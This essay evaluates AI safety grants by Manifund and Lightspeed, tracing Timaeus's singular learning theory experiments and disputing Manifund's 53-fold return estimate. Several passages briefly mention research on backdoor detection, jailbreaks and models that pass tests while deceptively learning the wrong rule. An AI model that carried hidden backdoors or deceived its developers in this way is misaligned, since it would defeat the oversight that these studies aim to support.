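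A reader of Manifund's case study suggested a way to stop small funders from avoiding projects that a large one might support. If a small funder gave a project $50,000 and Coefficient Giving later gave it $500,000, the project would use $50,000 of the new money to repay the small funder. Small funders would have a reason to back projects they expected Coefficient Giving to like. The arrangement would have suited Timaeus, whose regrantors could have spent their $143,200 again in 2025. It would do less for a theorist whom no large funder is likely to support, because that theorist's funders could not expect to be repaid.

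## What became of the funded theory projects

Jesse Hoogland's team asked Manifund for six months of funding to find out whether neural networks build their internal structure in phase transitions. The team, which became Timaeus, has since published enough experiments to show which of its early predictions held up. The other theory grantees are harder to trace, especially those Lightspeed funded.

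### Stages in two small networks

The team started with the toy model of superposition, the tiny network in its proposal. In early 2024, Timaeus reported that this network goes through the kind of transitions singular learning theory describes, and that the learning coefficient, λ, detects them. Two of the group's first papers were mostly or entirely finished before Timaeus launched in October 2023, so the August grant probably accounts for only part of that early output.

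Language models were a harder test. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained a language model with about 3 million weights and a model with about 50,000 weights that solves regression problems from examples in its prompt. Throughout training they estimated λ, the measure of a network's complexity, with this formula:

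estimated λ = nβ × (average loss nearby − loss at the current weights)

Here n is the number of training samples, and β sets how strongly the sampling is weighted towards low loss. To get the average, a program repeatedly nudges the weights at random while pulling them towards low loss and back towards their starting point. If many nearby settings give almost as low a loss as the current one, the average barely rises and λ is small.

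Hoogland and colleagues divided training into stages wherever λ briefly levelled off, then used separate measurements to find out what the model learned in each stage. The language model's training had five stages.

| Stage | Training steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | To predict the next word or word fragment from the current one |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | Common short phrases, and the use of word position |
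| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | The first part of the induction circuit, which attends to the previous word |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | The induction heads themselves, which let it continue earlier patterns |
| 5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

The regression model also went through five stages, and four of them coincided with clear changes in its behaviour or structure. Standard measures of curvature showed the boundaries between stages less clearly. Similar stages appeared when the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points.

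The complexity measure λ fell during the language model's third stage and the later stages of the regression model, even though in the usual transition a network moves to a region that is more accurate and more complex. A fall in complexity can also lower the free energy if the loss stays the same, but Hoogland and colleagues considered a full explanation an open problem. They had not established that changes in λ cause changes in what a network does, and did not claim that all networks develop this way.

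### Whether phase transitions were confirmed

The toy model learned through phase transitions, but this was only partly true of transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. Timaeus found that the stages in its transformers were consistent with phase transitions in a Bayesian sense, but not necessarily fast when measured in training steps. The fourth stage of the language model, for example, took up 17% of the training run. Timaeus therefore started calling them "developmental stages", a term from biology.

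The correction was honest, but it made the hypothesis harder to refute, because almost any long training run has periods of faster and slower change, whereas an abrupt transition is a fairly specific prediction. The remaining evidence is that the boundaries identified using λ matched independent measurements. Richardson went further and wrote that the existence and significance of phase transitions seemed to have been validated.

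In its closing report on Manifund, the team called the project "a major success" and said that researchers had validated the theory's main predictions in several settings. The team had also planned to sort the weights at each transition into those that jump and those that drive the jump, but had not yet done so.

In a later paper, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), Carroll, Hoogland, Farrugia-Roberts and Murfet studied models that learn from a fixed set of regression tasks. A model memorises the tasks if there are few and learns a general method if there are many. With an intermediate number, it learns the general method first and later abandons it for memorised answers. Timaeus's explanation is that the general method is simpler but memorising eventually gives more accurate answers on the training tasks, a trade-off between complexity and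 accuracy like the one in Watanabe's formula. All four had received support through Manifund or Lightspeed.

### Choosing which rule a network learns

By 2026 Timaeus was trying to control training as well as observe it. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained small transformers to decide whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. They excluded from the training data all incorrectly nested strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as "))((", so a network could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting the brackets. Its answers on the excluded strings would show which rule it had learned.

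Wang and Murfet used 30 trained networks to measure how giving more weight to each training example would change λ for each rule. Strings that would be correctly nested without two extra closing brackets at the end made the nesting rule more complex. Other strings, with nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, appeared to make the counting rule more complex. The theory predicts that training favours the simpler of two equally accurate rules, so adding examples that make one rule more complex should push networks towards the other.

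They then trained 100 new networks on each of three datasets.

| Training data | Predicted effect | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| Extra "almost nested" strings | Fewer networks learn nesting | 0.004 |
| Extra "almost equal" strings | More networks learn nesting | 0.497 |

Both changes had the predicted effect, and with the "almost nested" strings all 100 networks learned to count. But one prediction about the mechanism failed. Wang and Murfet expected the "almost equal" strings to make the counting rule more complex, but the strings lowered λ for both rules, especially nesting. They suggest that their method, which assumes very small changes to the data, may fail for larger ones.

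They also trained 16 language models with different weights on the words that their measurements associated with the induction circuit. Setting the weight to zero almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming. Quadrupling it made the circuit form sooner, often with three induction heads instead of one or two. The more notable result is that they could identify which data to remove from their measurements, since a network would be expected not to learn a skill without the data that teaches it.

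The bracket experiment resembles a real alignment problem, since an AI system could pass every test its developers run and still have learned the wrong rule. Wang and Murfet could influence which rule the network learned without giving it any examples on which the rules disagree. But they started with some networks that had already learned one rule and some that had learned the other. Developers worried about a deceptive model would not usually have deceptive and honest versions to compare.

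### An outside test on a larger model

Timaeus wrote in early 2025 that it had applied its methods to models with billions of weights, and that this had removed its main doubts about whether the methods were practical. In November 2026, Ji, Wang and Sun of the University of California, Los Angeles gave a less encouraging account in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They studied Pythia-1B, an open language model with 154 saved versions from different points in its training.

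The researchers first identified which of the model's 144 components help it match brackets, by removing or altering the components' outputs and checking how its predictions changed. They then measured the geometry around each component's weights. For the theory to help people monitor training, this geometry should change when a component becomes more important.

Changes in a basic measure of this geometry partly tracked changes in a component's effect, with a correlation of 0.51 for a typical component, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But the correlation was still 0.50 when Ji and colleagues replaced the component's own effect with the typical effect across the whole model, so the measure mostly tracked changes that the components shared. Another measure, closer to λ itself, was more specific to individual components, but for the 26 components that match brackets, its changes were almost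 unrelated to changes in their effects (0.09).

Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the usual way of estimating λ, which uses random nudges meant to explore the neighbourhood of the trained weights. In Pythia-1B, the nudges moved each weight by several times its typical size, far enough to change the model's predictions. When the researchers held the weights close enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate depended almost entirely on the method's starting assumptions. Timaeus's confidence about scaling therefore looks premature, at least for this model.

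The study covers one model and one artificial task. On brackets in ordinary text, the agreement between geometry and importance at the end of training fell from 0.64 to 0.16, though Ji and colleagues had not identified the relevant components for that setting. The study is also a sign that the research has spread beyond the people who started it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, gives developmental interpretability its own section. The team had forecast in 2023 that developmental interpretability would become a main branch of technical alignment research within a few years, and its recognition as a branch of interpretability at least partly fulfils that forecast.

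### From science to safety

The 2023 Manifund proposal also forecast concrete new alignment techniques within two years (by about August 2025). In early 2025, Timaeus acknowledged that it had not yet established whether the new understanding from its research would make AI safer. It aimed to demonstrate concrete safety improvements for frontier models within another 6 to 12 months.

Timaeus' second Manifund project was supposed to help with this. *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026) describes what happened to its four parts. Timaeus never published its work on using λ to tell whether a model passes a test through memorisation or real understanding, although some of the ideas went into a paper on compressing models. It did not build its planned detector for hidden "backdoor" behaviour, but other researchers succeeded with a closely related method. It dropped a project on jailbreaks,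 which are prompts that get round a model's safety training, and studied related questions elsewhere. The remaining part, on whether training favours simple but deceptive solutions, led to a position paper and then to the research behind *Patterning*.

Timaeus had received only about an eighth of the money it wanted, and said that its priorities had also changed. Even so, the result falls well short of the safety improvements it had aimed for. When Timaeus announced its merger into Resolution in June 2026, the founders wrote that no non-profit working on alignment theory had yet affected how deep learning works at the scale of the most advanced models. They thought that singular learning theory might provide "knobs" for influencing a model during training, but that other research would have to determine how to set them.

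The forecast of useful techniques within two years was too optimistic. *Patterning* is a new technique, but it arrived five months late and has worked only in small experiments. The original grant was still defensible, because its stated purpose was to find out whether the approach deserved more work, and the early experiments gave reasonable grounds for continuing.

### The other theorists on Manifund

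Damiano Fornasiere and Pietro Greiner used their grant much as they had planned. They spent three periods in London with their mentors at Google DeepMind and joined a wider group of researchers who use causal models to study AI incentives. In an update on the grant, they also reported reviewing literature in community psychology as well as AI, trying several formal definitions of disempowerment, and relating these to harm, goal-directedness and control. The update is evidence of serious work, but it doesn't give a final definition, so it doesn't show that they solved the problem they had set themselves. Their later move to Montreal suggests that the grant helped the two mathematicians move into full-time AI safety work, which Hubinger could reasonably count as a benefit even if the definitions turned out not to be useful.

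Gleave, who doubted singular learning theory, paid Matthew Farrugia-Roberts for six weeks to write a guide that would help other people judge it. Farrugia-Roberts reported using some of the money to plan the literature review and some to help test developmental interpretability. A plan was much less than Gleave had paid for, but Farrugia-Roberts went on to lead the writing of the final version of the paper on developmental stages and to co-write the one on regression models. The grant may have done more to produce new evidence about the theory than to explain it.

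### What Lightspeed's theorists would need to show

Manifund asks grantees to post public reports. For Lightspeed, the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $269,200 for "Hebbar Cognition Theory", but an outsider would have to find out what the project was before they could assess its results.

One Lightspeed grant clearly contributed to published research. The table lists $50,900 for "Carroll Developmental Interpretability", one of the projects on the border between theory and experiment. Liam Carroll helped with the regression experiments in the paper by Hoogland and colleagues, who credit Lightspeed with supporting his work.

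Another project, "Shai Interpretability Research", received $75,500. The recipient was probably Adam Shai. Shai uses computational mechanics, which studies what information about the past is needed to predict the future. Suppose a machine switches between two hidden states, one producing mostly 0s and the other mostly 1s. To predict the next digit well, an observer should keep track of how likely the machine is to be in each state. Researchers can calculate those probabilities exactly, then look for them inside a neural network trained on the digits.

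Ryan Kidd was already praising Shai's results in 2024, but he credited them to PIBBSS, so Lightspeed deserves only part of the credit. Resolution's founders list computational mechanics among the areas that excite them and call Simplex, which Shai co-founded, an excellent, growing institution. These people are knowledgeable, but they work on closely related theory and may be inclined to think well of it.

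James Payor published constructions related to Payor's lemma in March 2023, before Lightspeed opened, so they can't count as results of its grant. Orthogonal had also set out its plan before applications closed. To show that Lightspeed's money mattered, Payor would need later results, such as proofs of cooperation that hold for programs with limited time or uncertain beliefs, and Orthogonal would need progress on building an AI that pursues whatever formula its designers give it.

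Later funding is weak evidence of whether the research succeeded. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations for Payor in 2025 and 2026, and its growing recommendations for the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS), show that some evaluators still thought the research worth supporting. Lightspeed gave ACS general support, so it is hard to attribute any one result to that grant. Orthogonal's absence from the fund's 2026 list doesn't show that its research failed or even stopped.

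### The 53-fold return

Manifund argues that the first Timaeus grant repaid its whole regranting programme, and bases this on later funding. It borrows the method from start-up investing, where an early investment gains value when later investors pay more for the same fraction of the company. Manifund's calculation treats two sums as prices for the same fraction: the roughly $600,000 that Timaeus raised in 2023, and Timaeus's 20% share of Resolution's $160 million, which is about $32 million. The price has then risen about 53-fold, which would turn the regrantors' $143,200 into $7.6 million.

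Manifund says it assumes that all the donations in one year form a single funding round and that the organisation sells the same fraction of itself each year. The calculation doesn't account for how the second assumption affects earlier investors, who own a smaller part of a company after it issues new shares. If Timaeus had sold a fifth of itself in new shares in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, its 2023 investors would have kept 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of their original stake.

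The result also depends heavily on how much of Resolution's grant is credited to Timaeus. Manifund considers 20% conservative, but a funder paying for 40 to 80 staff, a lot of computing power and Geoffrey Irving's leadership might attribute much less of the grant to singular learning theory.

| Share credited to Timaeus | Amount credited | Multiple | Regrantors' stake | Stake after dilution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
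| 50% | $80 million | 133 | $19.1 million | $9.8 million |
| 20% | $32 million | 53 | $7.6 million | $3.9 million |
| 5% | $8 million | 13 | $1.9 million | $1.0 million |

Without dilution, the stake covers the programme's $5.2 million budget only if Timaeus deserves at least 14% of the credit. Dilution raises that threshold above Manifund's own figure of 20%.

The other assumption is that everyone who gave in 2023 took part in the same round. It oddly implies that, at a 53-fold return, the $29,400 Lightspeed added in its second tranche would now be worth about $1.6 million, slightly more than Lightspeed recommended for all seven of its speculative theory projects combined. Manifund's main argument for its regrantors is that they gave early, but its method gives them no extra credit for giving months before anyone else.

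A more basic fault is that the calculation measures money raised, not safety gained. By Manifund's method, MIRI's early donors would have looked very successful in 2020, after Open Philanthropy had given MIRI millions of dollars and just before MIRI's leader wrote that a major research push had largely failed. The method would also undervalue a theorist who solved an important problem alone for $30,000 and never needed a larger grant. Manifund similarly estimates a tenfold return for Apollo Research from an investment of about $20 million in Apollo's for-profit company, whose investors may care about its likely profits as well as safety.

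Coefficient Giving's decision is still some evidence about the research. Its staff presumably examined Timaeus's work before committing so much money, and they had more of it to examine than Hubinger did in 2023. But they were betting on what Resolution might do, and its founders say all their research bets could fail.

### Picking the winner afterwards

In its 2026 appeal to donors, Manifund argues that a few big successes are enough to show that regranting works. It asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank its past grants with hindsight, then presented six successes, five of them from the top of the ranking. Timaeus is the only theory project among the six.

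It is fair to compare one success with the cost of the whole programme, because the $5.2 million budget includes the failures. If a single grant did more good than all that money could have done elsewhere, the programme was worthwhile. But a donor would be mistaken to treat the success as evidence of skill, or as a guide to what the next $5 million will do.

If regrantors chose projects at random and each project had a 1% chance of later attracting an enormous grant, there would be an 87% chance of at least one such success among the 201 projects they had funded by mid-2026. Manifund could then describe how early its regrantors had been and publish their thoughtful reasons, even though they had no special ability to pick winners. Hubinger's knowledge of Hoogland makes pure luck an unlikely explanation in this case. But the size of Resolution's grant adds little to that evidence, because Manifund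 chose the example after seeing how it turned out.

### What an earlier start is worth

The calculation also assumes the regrantors deserve a full share of the credit for everything that followed. But if Richardson is right that the team would probably have raised its later money anyway, the regrantors gained Timaeus some months but did not create the whole organisation.

Manifund replies that a few months can be extremely valuable. It cites *AI 2040*, a forecast in which the leading AI company has a three-month lead when it fully automates AI research. If such a short lead could matter, starting an alignment project three months sooner could too. Hoogland said the money let his team start months earlier, which supports the claim that the grant saved time.

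This is a much better argument than the 53-fold return, but three months saved in 2023 do not necessarily mean three months saved when time matters most. Timaeus's later progress also depended on hiring, computing power and when Coefficient Giving was ready to fund it. A team that started later might have caught up once it had more money. It might equally have fallen further behind by missing a funding round or losing the research assistant it was trying to hire in August 2023.

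A rough estimate assumes that the whole delay would have persisted. Timaeus had about $2.5 million for 2025, so three months of its work that year cost about $625,000. If the regrantors' $143,200 put the research three months ahead, they got research worth more than four times what they gave. That would be an excellent grant, even though the figure is only about a twelfth of Manifund's. The estimate still measures the research's value by its cost, and if singular learning theory doesn't help with alignment, the main benefit of starting early will be that researchers find this out sooner.

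### What a fair test would count

A fair test would include every grant, even small ones and those that led to nothing. Manifund has made this fairly easy by publishing a list of all its grants. Lightspeed would have to say what each of its grants was for. Someone would then collect results from all the grantees, and independent experts would judge those results by criteria chosen in advance, preferably without knowing who funded the work.

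The test should also follow the applicants the programmes turned away. Suppose evaluators compared 50 projects that narrowly received money with 50 that narrowly missed out. If 10 of the funded projects and 7 of the others produced something useful, the money would have made the difference for about 3 of the 10. Lightspeed could do this because it had about 600 requests and some record of how evaluators ranked them. It would be harder for Manifund, because its regrantors often find projects through private conversations and nobody lists the people they decided not to encourage. Evaluators would have to use the unfunded proposals on Manifund's website, such as Paul Rapoport's, as an incomplete comparison.

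A third comparison would be with the grants an established fund made during the same period. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) report in *May 2023 to March 2024* that the Long-Term Future Fund approved 159 of 825 applications (19%) over those eleven months, close to Lightspeed's rate of about one in six. If experts judged the two sets of grants equally good, Lightspeed's evaluators and formula would have had no clear advantage over a committee, though they might still have found good projects that the committee missed.

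The programmes would be hard to compare on theory alone, even with a careful test, because they funded so few theory projects. In 2023 Lightspeed funded seven and Manifund's regrantors funded three. If each project had a 10% chance of an important result, there would be a 35% chance that all ten would fail, and one success could make either programme look far better than the other. A useful comparison would need several more years of grants, and judges willing to wait for results that may take a decade to test.
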